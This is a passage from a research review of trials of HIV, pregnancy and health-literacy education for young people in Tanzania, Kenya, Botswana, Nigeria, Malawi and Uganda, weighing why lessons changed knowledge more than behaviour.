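It is also unclear whether a fuller message would have reduced infection. "Abstinence-plus" programmes encourage abstinence but also teach safer sex. *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries* found two trials, with 1,700 participants in total, in which participants reported whether a doctor or nurse had diagnosed them with a sexually transmitted infection. Neither trial found a significant reduction. The review found limited evidence that such programmes reduce pregnancies. Because these trials relied on self-reports and took place in much richer countries, they are only a rough guide to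 what would have happened in Tanzania.

### Less change than people reported

In 2001/2, young men in the programme communities reported having fewer partners and using condoms more often, yet they had almost as much herpes as other young men. This is much easier to explain if their behaviour had changed less than they claimed.

Reporting bias is a systematic error in what people tell researchers. If both groups in a trial hide the truth equally often, a real difference between them will usually look smaller. But if lessons make people less willing to admit to risky behaviour, a survey can show an improvement that never happened. The survey found that 19% of young men in the programme communities and 28% elsewhere reported more than one partner in the past year. It would have found the same figures if the true rate was 28% in both groups, but a third of the men in the programme communities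 who had more than one partner had learned not to admit it.

There is good evidence that young people in the area often misreported their sex lives. Researchers there compared five ways of finding out: biological tests, a face-to-face questionnaire, a questionnaire young people filled in themselves with some help, in-depth interviews, and observation by fieldworkers who joined in village life. In 1998, before the lessons began, many adolescents answered both questionnaires. Among those who reported having had sex, 38% of males and 59% of females reported it in only one of the two. Among those whose biological tests showed they had had sex, only 58% of males and 29% of females reported it in both.

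Young women answered more honestly in the in-depth interviews than in the surveys. Six of the women interviewed had a sexually transmitted infection. Only one of the six had reported having sex in any of four surveys, but five reported it in the interviews.

These findings show that the answers were unreliable, but there is only indirect evidence that the lessons made them less reliable. *Inconsistencies in Self-Reporting of Sexual Activity Among Young People in Nairobi, Kenya* found that young people at school were more likely than others to misreport their sexual experience, and suggested that programmes encouraging abstinence may make pupils less willing to disclose it.

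In Tanzania, the differences in reported behaviour were generally smaller in the second survey. Doyle and colleagues suggest that people may have answered more honestly years after the lessons, but the effect may also have worn off. *Recall, relevance and application of an in-school sexual and reproductive health intervention* (2013) describes interviews with 23 people seven to nine years after they were taught. Most remembered the programme fondly, but few could recall specific details.

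A better questionnaire solves only part of the problem. *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* reviewed studies of audio computer-assisted self-interviewing in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. In this method, people hear recorded questions and enter their answers privately. They were more likely to report forced sex, multiple partners and transactional sex this way than to an interviewer. However, neither method was consistently more accurate in the five comparisons that checked answers against biological tests. The computer was more accurate in one, the interviewer was more accurate in another, and the other three found no significant difference.

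Blood test results don't depend on honest reporting, and they suggest that behaviour changed little, or not in the ways that mattered most for infection. The remaining explanations are about why young people who knew the risks kept taking them.

### Pupils who could not act on what they knew

Some of the trial's researchers looked for reasons in the villages. They interviewed 92 participants in depth, and pairs of fieldworkers in their twenties lived with the families of young people in the trial and joined in their daily activities. *The need to promote behaviour change at the cultural level* reports their findings.

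For most young women, sex was an important source of income. Families increasingly expected teenage girls to provide their own soap, underwear and food at school, but the girls had few ways to earn money, and men repeatedly offered them cash or gifts. *Transactional sex amongst young people in rural northern Tanzania* (Wamoyi, Wight and colleagues, 2010) found that this kind of exchange was the basis of most relationships outside marriage. Besides these necessities, some young women wanted skin cream or money to start a business, and a girl who received nothing for sex could expect other girls to laugh at her. The practice also discouraged condom use, because many men would not pay if they had to use one.

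Women in the 2007/8 survey were on average four years younger than their most recent partner. Dellar and colleagues explain that such age gaps are dangerous because older men are more likely to have HIV and a young woman may find it harder to insist that an older man use a condom. A girl who knew these risks could still need money from an older partner.

Condoms were also hard to get. Clinics were typically a walk of 3 to 10 kilometres away, supplies were unreliable, and young people feared that staff would not keep their visits secret. But access was only part of the problem. The volunteers sold just over 3,000 condoms a year, or about 300 in each programme community, and said they struggled to sell them. Villagers suspected that the volunteers didn't use condoms themselves, and the volunteers and their partners generally confirmed that they didn't.

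This account is detailed and plausible, but fieldwork cannot show how many infections each obstacle caused. The researchers also declare an "intellectual, academic and personal interest" in showing that the programme worked, which might have inclined them to blame village life rather than the lessons. But they also criticise the curriculum for failing to recognise how fundamental transactional sex was. A more serious problem is that the account explains girls' infections better than boys'. Young men generally had more money and power, and they reported the most change in behaviour, but herpes was almost as common among them as among young men elsewhere.

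If girls' circumstances were the main obstacle, changing them should help, and the trial of cash payments in Malawi suggests that it does. *The SHAZ! Project*, a pilot trial in Zimbabwe, is less encouraging. It tested a programme that tried to change young women's circumstances as well as their knowledge. Seven of the 158 women in the programme caught HIV, as did seven of the 157 in the comparison group. Unintended pregnancies were about 40% less common in the programme group, but the confidence interval (0.37–1.01) just included no effect. The trial was much too small to settle whether changing circumstances helps.

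### Norms that did not move

Boys also faced pressure to have sex. A boy who had not had sex by 15 was likely to face ridicule, and one young man told the researchers he had started at 11 because his friends laughed at him. Men admired those who could seduce desirable women, and some fathers joked with their older sons about sex.

In both surveys, fewer than 30% of either sex in either group gave the desired answers to all three questions about a girl's right to refuse sex. The lessons improved young men's answers at first, but in 2001/2 almost four in five young men in the programme communities still did not fully accept that right.

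Norms about sex also conflicted with one another. *Contradictory sexual norms and expectations for young people in rural Northern Tanzania* describes a culture that expected pupils to abstain and young women to be respectable, but also had permissive expectations, such as many villagers' belief that men needed sex. Young people coped by hiding their relationships, which made it easier to change partners quickly or have several at once. Secrecy also meant that parents could not encourage a couple to stay together or warn them about the risks.

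Pupils often learned new facts without giving up old beliefs. Some who had learned about HIV still believed that traditional medicine could treat AIDS. Villagers generally thought of AIDS as a disease of towns and immoral people, and often attributed deaths from it to witchcraft. A pupil could therefore answer the survey questions correctly without feeling in any danger. Plummer and colleagues found that the programme taught pupils about risks but apparently did not convince them that they were at risk themselves.

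Most adults had little to do with the programme, and many knew almost nothing about what it taught. One head teacher said some parents complained that "their children are being taught prostitution". Young people had low status in the villages, so even several year groups of well-taught pupils had little power to change what everyone else believed.

The evidence on norms also has gaps. Only young people answered the surveys, and the three questions cover only a small part of what a community believes. The Zimbabwean trial included efforts to involve parents and other adults but did not reduce infection either, though many of the young people there had attended few sessions.

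### Worm lessons in Kenya

HIV education might be an unusually hard case, because sex is private, involves another person and is often difficult to discuss. Lessons on preventing intestinal worms avoid most of these difficulties. In *The Illusion of Sustainability*, Kremer and Miguel studied a programme in 75 primary schools in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya where more than 90% of pupils had worms. Children catch some kinds of worm from soil or other things contaminated with faeces, and another kind from lake water.

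In 1998, 25 of the schools began receiving deworming drugs and lessons on washing hands, wearing shoes and avoiding infected water. Two teachers from each school had a full day of training, and a field team gave lectures several times a year. The teaching cost at least $0.44 per pupil per year, almost as much as a nearby Tanzanian programme spent on buying and delivering the drugs.

In early 1999, fieldworkers inspected the pupils' hands, uniforms and feet, so two of the three results are based on measured behaviour. The table compares these schools with 25 others that had not yet started the programme.

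| Behaviour | Schools with lessons | Schools without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing shoes (observed) | 24% | 26% |
| Clean hands and uniform (observed) | 59% | 60% |
| Days in contact with fresh water in the past week (reported) | 2.4 | 2.2 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Perhaps the drugs made pupils feel safe enough to ignore the lessons. Kremer and Miguel checked this by looking at girls aged 13 and over, who did not receive the drugs because of concerns about birth defects. In the schools with lessons, 39% of these girls wore shoes, compared with 42% in the other schools.

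Kremer and Miguel argue that families were unwilling to pay for protection that mostly benefited other people. Shoes cost money, and a child without worms doesn't spread them to others who share the same ground and water. Few families would pay for the drugs either. In 2001, 75% of households took them at schools that offered them free, compared with 19% at randomly chosen schools that charged an average of about $0.30 per child.

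The same project shows that stated intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour. Staff asked some pupils whether they planned to come to school on treatment day and whether staff should bring pills for them, and 98% said yes to both. Asking did not increase the number who took the drugs, and only 54% of all the pupils in that part of the study took them.

This is strong evidence that lessons can fail to change behaviour even when nobody has to persuade a partner and researchers can observe the result directly. It is weaker evidence that people knew what to do and didn't do it, because parents could name on average only 1.8 of ten common symptoms of worm infection. This suggests that the lessons had not spread much knowledge beyond the classroom.

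### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation is that behaviour changed less than people reported. Tests showed that many young people had given false answers, although nobody has shown directly that the lessons made their answers less honest. This explains why the surveys looked better than the blood tests, but not why behaviour changed so little.

Obstacles to acting on knowledge rank second, because fieldwork, the age gaps between partners and the Malawian cash trial all support this explanation, at least for girls. Unchanged norms rank third. They explain boys' behaviour better, but the evidence comes from fieldwork and three survey questions, and no trial in Tanzania, Zimbabwe or South Africa shifted norms and then measured infections. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a girl who needs money for soap also lives among people who think that accepting a gift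 obliges her to have sex.

The restrictions on teaching about condoms rank fourth. They left pupils confused, but the programme worked around some of the restrictions, and broader messages elsewhere have not clearly reduced infection. Learning in the comparison group ranks fifth because it narrowed the gap in knowledge but does not easily explain the herpes results in both surveys. The possibility that the trial was too small or too short ranks sixth. The second survey tested this explanation, which remains plausible only as a reason the trial might have missed a modest effect on HIV. Poor delivery ranks last for Tanzania because the exercise books and examination results there are evidence against it, though a longer course with better teaching methods has not been tested there.

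## Which African programmes did change behaviour?

A few programmes changed what young people did as well as what they knew. In Kenya and Botswana, lessons of an hour or less about which men are most likely to have HIV seem to have reduced teenage pregnancy. Free school uniforms also reduced pregnancy in Kenya, cash payments in Malawi appear to have reduced herpes, and a television drama in Nigeria led more young people to take an HIV test. There is only weak evidence that any of these programmes reduced HIV.

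### Free uniforms and the official curriculum in Kenya

Kenya's official HIV curriculum told primary school pupils to abstain from sex until marriage. Its textbook didn't mention condoms. In early 2003 few schools taught the subject, often because teachers didn't know how, and the government was starting to train them.

This allowed Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (*Education, HIV, and Early Fertility*, 2015) to test the lessons in 328 primary schools in the west of the country. They randomly divided the schools into four groups. In the first, three teachers from each school took a five-day course on the curriculum. In the second, pupils in grade 6 received a free school uniform, worth about $6, and another about 18 months later if they were still at the school. The third group received both programmes and the fourth received neither.

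The researchers followed 19,289 pupils for seven years, from an average age of 13.5 to 20.5. Fieldworkers visited the schools unannounced and read out the names of the original pupils, and the children present said who had left, married or become pregnant. At the end, the team tested the young people for HIV and herpes (HSV-2). Just over half were fairly easy to find. The team picked 29% of the rest at random, searched for them across Kenya and Uganda, and found about four in five, so the final results represent roughly 91% of the original group. Fewer than 1% had HIV, too few to compare the programmes on HIV.

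Pupils whose teachers had taken the course were 50% more likely to say that a teacher had mentioned HIV in the past week, and they knew somewhat more about it. But the girls were just as likely to become pregnant as girls in the comparison schools, and no less likely to have herpes. Fewer became pregnant outside marriage in the first three years (a drop of 1.4 percentage points, or about 30%), but more became pregnant within it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that some girls married early because the lessons presented marriage as the safe place for sex.

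Some of these schools also held a debate on whether to teach children how to use condoms, and an essay competition on ways to avoid HIV. Afterwards, more pupils named condoms as a way to protect themselves, but the number who reported using one did not rise.

The uniforms did more. After three years, they had reduced the share of girls who dropped out by 3.1 percentage points, from 18.8% in the comparison schools, and the share who had ever been pregnant by 2.7 points, from 16%. After five years, the reduction in pregnancy was 4.4 points, from 33%. These are large effects for about $12 worth of clothing. A likely reason is that pregnant girls generally had to leave school, so making school cheaper gave girls more to lose by becoming pregnant.

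But the uniforms alone did not reduce herpes, which 11.8% of girls in the comparison schools had by the end. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 15%. Only the combination of uniforms and lessons reduced herpes among girls, to 9.5%, and that reduction is significant only at the 10% level. Boys showed no similar reduction. The combination reduced pregnancy less than uniforms alone did.

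Duflo and colleagues explain this by distinguishing committed relationships from casual ones. In their account, a girl in a committed relationship has unprotected sex more often, so she is more likely to become pregnant, while a girl with casual partners is more likely to catch an infection. Cheaper schooling gives girls a reason to avoid pregnancy, but some do so by having casual relationships instead of committed ones. The lessons push girls towards marriage instead. Together, the two programmes can reduce unprotected sex without moving girls from one kind of relationship to the other. They built this model to fit the results and did not formally test it, so it may be wrong in its details. But the results themselves show that pregnancy and infection rates can change independently, so a fall in pregnancy does not prove a fall in infection.

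### A talk about older men

In *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (2011), Dupas tested a different message in the same schools. In 2004, a project officer from a charity visited 71 of them, chosen at random, and spoke to grade 8 pupils for 40 minutes. The pupils, who were about 15, first filled in an anonymous questionnaire on who was most likely to have HIV. Then they watched a ten-minute cartoon in which a shopkeeper offers a schoolgirl gifts and money, and discussed relationships between girls and older men. During the discussion, the officer wrote the HIV rates for Kisumu, a nearby city, on the blackboard. Among males, the rate was 4% at ages 15 to 19, 13% at 20 to 24, 28% at 25 to 29, and 32% for men in their thirties.

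Only 29% of the girls knew that men over 25 were more likely to have HIV than teenage boys. The usual campaign message, that anyone can give you HIV, is true but leaves out this difference in risk.

Before the talk, an older man could easily look like the better choice. A girl could see that he had money but not whether he had HIV, and he was more likely to marry her if she became pregnant. In the comparison schools, 45% of girls who became pregnant by someone less than five years older were married to him, compared with 82% of those whose partner was more than ten years older. Girls learned from the figures on the blackboard that choosing an older man carried a risk they had not known about.

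The talk also gave girls a practical way to reduce their risk. The official lessons treated all sex outside marriage as equally dangerous, so a girl who was going to have sex anyway learned nothing about how to make it safer. After the talk, she could reduce her risk by choosing a boy her own age, without having to give up relationships or persuade a man to use a condom. The official lessons tried to change whether teenagers had sex (what economists call the extensive margin), while the talk tried to change what kind of sex they had and with whom (the intensive margin). Dupas suspected that teenagers would respond more readily on the intensive margin.

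The talk could also have backfired. Boys have less money than men, so a girl who depended on gifts might have needed two boyfriends to replace one older partner. And girls who had been avoiding sex might have decided that sex with their classmates was safe enough.

About a year later, 5.4% of girls from the comparison schools were pregnant or had already given birth. The rate was 1.5 percentage points lower in the schools that had the talk, a reduction of 28%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from a drop of about 3.1 points to a rise of 0.1, so the result narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. The teacher training, which half of the 328 schools had received, made no difference.

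The fall seems to have come from pregnancies by older men, as the theory predicts. Among girls in the comparison schools who had started childbearing, 49% had a partner more than five years older, and the talk reduced this share by 22 percentage points. In an earlier version of the study, Dupas (2009) combined this result with the overall fall and estimated that pregnancies by older men had fallen by 61%, while pregnancies by boys of a similar age had not increased. But the published analysis of partners' ages covers only 134 girls, so these estimates are much less certain than the overall fall.

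Pupils who went on to secondary school were also asked about their behaviour. In the earlier version, boys who had heard the talk were 12 percentage points more likely than others to say they had had sex, and girls were 8 points more likely. Girls were also more likely to report using a condom the last time they had sex. So the talk may have led pupils to have more sex, but more safely. Dupas points out that the pupils may have recognised the charity that had visited them and answered its survey more frankly, which would explain some of the reported increase in sex.

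The talk may also have harmed girls who missed it. Among pregnant girls one grade lower in the same schools, partners more than ten years older were 17 percentage points more common than in the comparison schools. Men turned down by the older girls may have approached younger ones instead. The numbers are again small, but if the programme moved the danger to younger girls, the 28% overstates what it achieved.

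Dupas had no data on infections, because a 2007 pilot found that HIV and other infections were too rare in this age group for the trial to detect a difference. The talk cost just under $2,000 to reach about 1,300 girls, or slightly less than $100 for each pregnancy prevented.

### Near-peers and teachers in Botswana

The talk in Kenya differed from the official lessons in content, but it was also given by a visitor rather than a teacher. A trial in Botswana kept the message the same and varied the messenger. In *The messenger matters* (2026), Angrist and Anabwani randomly divided 343 schools, across about a third of the country, into three groups. Near-peers gave the lesson in 113 schools, a teacher was supposed to give it in 114, and the other 116 continued with their usual sex education. The trial ran in 2014 and 2015 and covered about 22,000 girls, most aged 12 to 16.

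A near-peer is an instructor slightly older than the pupils, someone the pupils may look up to. In this trial the near-peers were on average 20 years younger than the teachers. They were selected competitively and received a small daily stipend. The teachers were the schools' guidance and counselling staff, already responsible for sex education. The same trainers prepared both groups to give a one-hour class based on the Kenyan talk. The class included a graph of HIV rates by age, a short video of a girl turning down an older man, and a discussion.

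Angrist and Anabwani asked the girls which age group of men was most likely to have HIV, right after the lesson and a year later. They also recorded how many became pregnant. The table gives the rate in the comparison schools and the change, in percentage points, in the other two groups.

| Outcome | Comparison schools | Change with near-peers | Change with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which men are most likely to have HIV, straight after | 11.5% | +44.2 | +17.4 |
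| Knows this 12 months later | 11.5% | +8.8 | +4.2 |
| Became pregnant during the year | 0.493% | −0.206 | +0.067 |

Lessons from near-peers and from teachers both changed beliefs, and about a quarter of the gain remained in each group after a year. But pregnancy fell only where near-peers gave the lesson, by 0.206 points, or 42% (p = 0.036). It rose slightly in the teachers' group, but the rise was not statistically significant.

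The near-peers reduced pregnancy from about five girls in every thousand to three. If a third of the girls in the trial were in the near-peers' schools, that means about 16 fewer pregnancies. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.013 to 0.399 percentage points, or 3% to 81% in relative terms. If classmates missed or misreported a dozen pregnancies, the conclusion could change.

Fieldworkers counted pregnancies by reading out the girls' names at school and asking classmates why any were missing. They asked school staff the same question and used the higher of the two totals. Visits to the girls' homes confirmed over 90% of the reported pregnancies, so few reports were false, but the visits don't show how many pregnancies went unreported. Botswana's law required pregnant girls to leave school for a year, so most pregnancies would have been hard to hide from classmates.

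Angrist and Anabwani conclude that pupils believed both the teachers and the near-peers but changed their behaviour only in response to the near-peers. Perhaps pupils ignored their teachers, or took risks to show their independence. But only about a third of the schools in the teachers' group sent back the answers their pupils gave after the lesson. Many teachers at the other schools may never have taught it, which would also fit the results. The teachers who did teach it seem to have changed beliefs about as much as the near-peers did.

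If a third of the teachers gave the lesson, and it worked as well as when near-peers gave it, pregnancy in the whole teachers' group would have fallen by about 0.07 points, 0.14 less than in the near-peers' group. The difference in the trial was 0.273, with an interval from 0.045 to 0.501, which easily includes 0.14. The near-peers may therefore have done better mainly because they turned up to teach. A ministry would still have a good reason to hire them, but it would be wrong to conclude that teenagers won't act on what a teacher tells them.

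### The pre-policy plan

The first results from Botswana, in August 2016, seemed much less encouraging than the article published ten years later. *Ambiguous results and clear decision-making* is an account by Evidence Action, a charity that supported the programme, which was then called No Sugar. The government had promised to back a national version if the trial showed that the programme worked. Before anyone had seen the results, the partners agreed on a "pre-policy plan" for what they would do after each possible outcome. They would expand the programme only if pregnancy fell clearly and significantly, and girls learned and remembered which men were most likely to have HIV and chose younger partners.

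The results did not clearly meet these conditions. Girls sometimes gasped when they learned that 45% of 40-year-old men in Botswana had HIV, but they struggled to recall the figures later. Many of the "sugar daddies" were in their twenties, while the lesson had focused on men in their forties. One measure of pregnancy fell, but another, a visual check that staff called "tummy-spotting", rose slightly in one of the two groups that received the lesson. The partners kept to their plan and did not expand the programme. Young 1ove, the charity that ran it (now called Youth Impact), began to redesign the lesson.

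The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Evidence Action does not say which group showed the increase. An increase in the teachers' group would match the published figures, which are also slightly higher there. If the increase was in the near-peers' group, the 42% reduction depends on which measure is more accurate. The main text of the 2026 article uses the reports from classmates and staff and doesn't mention the visual check. That choice is defensible, because a visual check in school would miss girls who had already left. But a p-value of 0.036 is weaker evidence when the researchers had more than one measure of pregnancy and two groups to examine. Angrist also co-founded the charity that ran the programme, although he and his partners had reported the unwelcome results and acted on them.

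Together, the accounts suggest that the near-peers probably prevented some pregnancies, but the number is very uncertain. The effect is easier to believe because almost the same lesson had reduced pregnancy in Kenya a decade earlier. The partners' decision not to take the programme nationwide still looks right. Even on the published figures, within a year girls had lost about three-quarters of the knowledge they gained, and the plan required them to retain it. Without the plan, the partners could easily have chosen the favourable measure and expanded the programme.

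### A television drama in Nigeria

*MTV Shuga*, a drama series about HIV, reached young people outside school. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the third series in a summary also titled *MTV Shuga*. The MTV Staying Alive Foundation filmed that series in Nigeria in 2013, and its eight 22-minute episodes starred well-known local actors and musicians. The stories dealt with the stigma of having HIV, corrected myths about how it spreads and encouraged viewers to get tested.

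*The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera, 2019) tested the series *Shuga* with about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25. Some watched *Shuga*, while a comparison group watched a drama with no educational content. Eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers were twice as likely to get tested for HIV, and the women among them were 55% less likely to test positive for chlamydia.

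The chlamydia rate could have fallen because the women were having safer sex, or because more of them visited a clinic and received antibiotics, which cure chlamydia. Either would benefit them, but only safer sex would also protect them from herpes. The researchers also gave some viewers information about other people's attitudes, to see whether the wish to fit in would strengthen the effect, but it made no significant difference. Viewers who said they were more absorbed in the story changed more, which suggests that the drama itself contributed to the effect.

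### Cash in Malawi

The Malawian programme worked without teaching anything about HIV. Baird, Garfein and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of a Cash Transfer Programme for Schooling on Prevalence of HIV*, studied monthly payments to never-married girls and young women aged 13 to 22 in Zomba, a poor southern district with high rates of HIV. The areas that received the money were chosen by lot. In some of these areas schoolgirls had to attend school to receive it, and in others they received it unconditionally.

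After 18 months, 7 of the 490 schoolgirls who received cash had HIV, compared with 17 of the 799 who didn't. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.36 (0.14–0.91) for HIV and 0.24 (0.09–0.65) for herpes. The amount of money didn't affect the results, according to Thomas's digest for the Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health.

Girls who had already dropped out of school when the programme began did not benefit in the same way. The money brought 57% of them back to school, compared with 12% of similar girls who received nothing. But 23 of the 210 who received cash had HIV after 18 months, compared with 17 of the 207 who didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some of these girls may have caught HIV before the payments started.

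Among the schoolgirls, the money seems to have worked by changing who they had sex with and how often. Of the 500 who received it, 4 reported a partner over 25, compared with 20 of the 826 who didn't. Recipients were also less likely to report having sex every week, but no less likely to report unprotected sex. Smith, Hein and Bagenda (2019), in *Cash transfers and HIV/HSV-2 prevalence*, reanalysed the original data and found that the payments had no effect on the girls' awareness of HIV. In MEMA kwa Vijana, by contrast, knowledge rose but infections did not fall.

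The reanalysis also weakens the result for HIV. With a different but equally reasonable statistical model, the odds ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.54, and its interval (0.19–1.54) included 1, the value for no effect. The result for herpes held under every method Smith and colleagues tried. But they questioned how the original team chose the areas for blood tests. The team tested girls in all 27 areas with unconditional payments but in only about half of those with conditional ones, a split that random selection would be unlikely to produce.

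Later trials have been less encouraging. Smith and colleagues cite a South African trial in which young women who received cash for attending school caught HIV at about the same rate as those who did not. In another trial, orphaned girls whose school costs were paid were more likely to stay in school and less likely to marry, but after five years HIV and herpes were as common among them as in the comparison group.

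### What the successes have in common

Most of these programmes made a safer choice easier or more attractive. The talks in Kenya and Botswana gave girls a reason to prefer boys their own age. The uniforms gave them a reason to avoid pregnancy, and the cash made it easier to do without an older man's money. All these choices were less demanding than abstinence. *Shuga* fits this pattern less well, although taking an HIV test is also one specific step viewers could take without a partner's agreement.

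The successful lessons were also short. The Kenyan talk took 40 minutes, the class in Botswana an hour, and all eight episodes of *Shuga* just under three hours. This suggests that the Tanzanian pupils' problem was not a need for more than their 24 hours of teaching, at least if the aim is to change one decision. The lessons were delivered mostly by outsiders: a visitor from a charity, near-peers and television actors.

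But programmes with the same features have failed elsewhere. In the Zimbabwean trial, trained school leavers taught young people for years, and neither HIV nor herpes fell. The South African payments resembled the Malawian ones but also failed. A young messenger or a cash payment is therefore not enough by itself, and it is easy to find common features in a few successes when the failures are ignored.

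The test was also easier for the successful programmes in one respect, because researchers measured most of them within 8 to 18 months, while the Tanzanian team went back after almost nine years. Among the successes, only the uniforms had a similarly long follow-up. By the seventh year, 46% of the girls who received them had started childbearing, compared with 49% of the others, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Neither trial of the talk about older men measured infections, and the Kenyan uniforms did not reduce infections even while they were reducing pregnancy.

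The evidence is strongest for the importance of a usable choice. Two trials in different countries, ten years apart, found fewer pregnancies after nearly the same lesson, although both results were of borderline statistical significance. The evidence for near-peers comes from one trial, in which many of the teachers may not have taught the lesson. Near-peers were not asked to teach abstinence in any of these trials, so we cannot tell how much of their success came from who taught the lesson and how much from its useful content.

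## Does teaching people to judge claims change what they do?

In trials in East Africa and India, pupils learned to judge claims better, and much of the improvement lasted for months. There is far less evidence that they then behaved differently, and none of the trials measured harm.

These courses teach a general skill that pupils have to apply to claims nobody has warned them about. In that respect they are closer to AI literacy than HIV education is, since a lesson on HIV prepares pupils for one known danger.

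### Ten lessons on health claims

Informed Health Choices is a family of courses that teach people to question claims about treatments. If a neighbour says that a herbal drink cured her malaria, a pupil who has taken one of these courses should ask whether the neighbour would have recovered without it, since one person's experience can't settle that. The secondary-school version teaches nine principles in ten 40-minute lessons, including that treatments can do harm as well as good, that new treatments are not always better, and that small studies can mislead.

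*Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three cluster-randomised trials from Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 schools and 11,344 students. In half of the schools, one teacher attended a two- or three-day workshop and then taught the Informed Health Choices lessons over one term in 2022. The other schools followed their usual curriculum, which did not cover critical thinking about health.

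The test had 18 multiple-choice questions, two for each principle, and students needed nine correct answers to pass. Someone guessing would pass about 11% of the time. Just after the course, 58.1% of taught students passed, compared with 25.7% of students who did not take the course. A year later the figures were 52.6% and 28.7%, a difference of 25.6 percentage points (21.1–30.0) after adjusting for differences between schools. That is a large effect for ten lessons, but almost half of the taught students still failed, and only 15.5% reached the 14 correct answers that the researchers counted as mastery.

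Chesire and colleagues report that students retained 88.3% of what they had learned. They subtracted the 10.8% who would pass by guessing from the pass rates on the first test and a year later, then divided the later result by the earlier one: (52.6 − 10.8) ÷ (58.1 − 10.8). This calculation uses only the taught schools, so it ignores the small improvement in the others. Comparing the two groups gives a better measure of what the lessons achieved. The taught students' lead shrank from 33.3 points to 25.6, so about 77% of the course's effect remained.

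In addition, 27% of the students did not take the second test, many of them probably because they had changed schools or dropped out. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Kenya the missing students had scored about 5% lower on the first test than those who stayed. Losing weaker students makes it look as if students remembered more than they did. It affects the comparison between taught and untaught students less, because both groups lost similar shares. When the researchers corrected for the small difference in those shares in the way least favourable to the course, the taught students' lead in average score fell only from 12.3 points to 11.1.

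The effect was larger in Rwanda than in Kenya. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues, 2025) found that 50.5% of taught students in Rwanda passed after a year, compared with 19.5% of untaught students. In Kenya, the figures were 53.2% and 32.2%.

Poor delivery does not seem to have been a serious problem, but the lessons took longer than planned. *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health* (Chesire, Oxman and colleagues, 2024) found that the Kenyan teachers gave all ten lessons but averaged 74 minutes on each. The lesson on why researchers assign people to groups at random took two hours. Teachers who had felt confident after the workshop later said that this lesson and another on the size of studies confused them too. To make room, some schools cut physical education and revision time.

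### From the test to real claims

Students taking a multiple-choice test know there is a claim to assess, but outside school they have to notice claims themselves. To check whether they could, the researchers used an exercise they called a diary. A year after the course, they picked ten students at random from each school and asked them to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week. The students had to say what the claim was, what it was based on and whether it was reliable.

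| What students got right | Taught | Not taught | Adjusted difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health action | 70.8% | 62.4% | 8.4 (2.8 to 13.9) |
| Its claimed effect | 63.4% | 58.1% | 5.6 (−0.2 to 11.4) |
| What the claim was based on* | 61.3% | 53.1% | 7.9 (1.0 to 14.8) |
| Whether the claim was reliable* | 61.6% | 41.8% | 16.1 (8.5 to 23.7) |

*Only among students who had answered the earlier questions correctly.

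This is good evidence of transfer, because the students chose the claims themselves. But the last two rows exclude students who had already made a mistake. Among all students who filled in the diary, 23% of the taught group and 12% of the others correctly identified a claim and judged its reliability. The course roughly doubled the share who could do this, but more than three-quarters of the taught students still could not.

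The diary also asked whether students would take the action and why, and here the two groups differed much less. Taught students were 6.5 percentage points more likely to mention the claim's reliability (confidence interval −1.3 to 14.4), and 83.5% of them gave personal experience as a reason, compared with 90.4% of the others. Chance could explain both gaps. One of the course's nine principles is that personal experience alone is a poor basis for judging a treatment, but many students who had learned to judge a claim apparently still relied on personal experience when deciding whether to act on it.

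When asked directly, 88% of students who took the course said they had used what they learned. This figure has no comparison group, because students who had not taken the course could not be asked the same question. Students who took it may also have been reluctant to admit ignoring something useful.

An earlier trial of a course for younger children had a similar pattern. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) followed children aged 10 to 12 at 120 Ugandan schools. The lessons used a comic book and took about 12 hours. A year later, 80.1% of taught children passed a 24-question test, compared with 51.5% of the others. But when asked about the last treatment claim they had heard, 53.7% of taught children said they had thought about what it was based on, compared with 48.8% of the others. The adjusted difference was 4.1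 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Taught children were also no more likely to say they knew both the advantages and the disadvantages of the last treatment they had used. School attendance and examination marks were about the same in both groups, although many schools did not supply these records.

The untaught children's pass rate had almost doubled from 26.8% in a year, and the researchers could not explain why. Practice from the first test may have helped. As in the Tanzanian HIV trial, the comparison group improved without the programme. If the researchers had tested only the taught children, they would have credited the lessons with all of those children's progress.

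### Side effects of the lessons

Researchers who evaluate teaching rarely check whether it did any harm. Chesire and colleagues did, and most of what they found was mild. About four in five students who took the lessons said they had challenged their teachers or parents because of them, and between 14% and 20% of students described such challenges as a bad experience. The lessons were stressful for 18%. The researchers asked these questions only in schools that taught the lessons, so they could not tell how many students would have argued with their parents anyway.

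More worryingly, half of the teachers said they had seen students sometimes or often relying on the unreliable claims that the lessons used as examples. The researchers do not know how many students did this. A student may remember a striking claim but forget that the teacher presented it as unreliable. Anyone who shows a class deepfakes or false headlines should check weeks later which of them the students believe.

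None of these trials measured health outcomes or recorded whether taught students bought fewer useless remedies or used effective treatments more often. Chesire and colleagues argue that better judgement could reduce waste and suffering as students grow older, but they acknowledge that a lack of health services and reliable information limits what judgement can achieve. A student who knows which treatment works may live a day's walk from a clinic that stocks it, and young people in Mwanza had the same difficulty with condoms.

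The same team designed the course, wrote the test, ran the trials and combined the results. Two outside researchers assessed the risk of bias and rated the certainty of the one-year results as moderate, because of the missing students. The larger problem is that the test closely matches the lessons, so the results are good evidence that students learned the nine principles but weak evidence of any later effects, such as changes in what they do or less harm.

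### Telling true news from false

Media literacy courses apply the same idea to news. The largest classroom trial took place in Bihar, India's poorest state, where misinformation about health is common. 55% of students in the comparison group believed exorcism can cure a snake bite.

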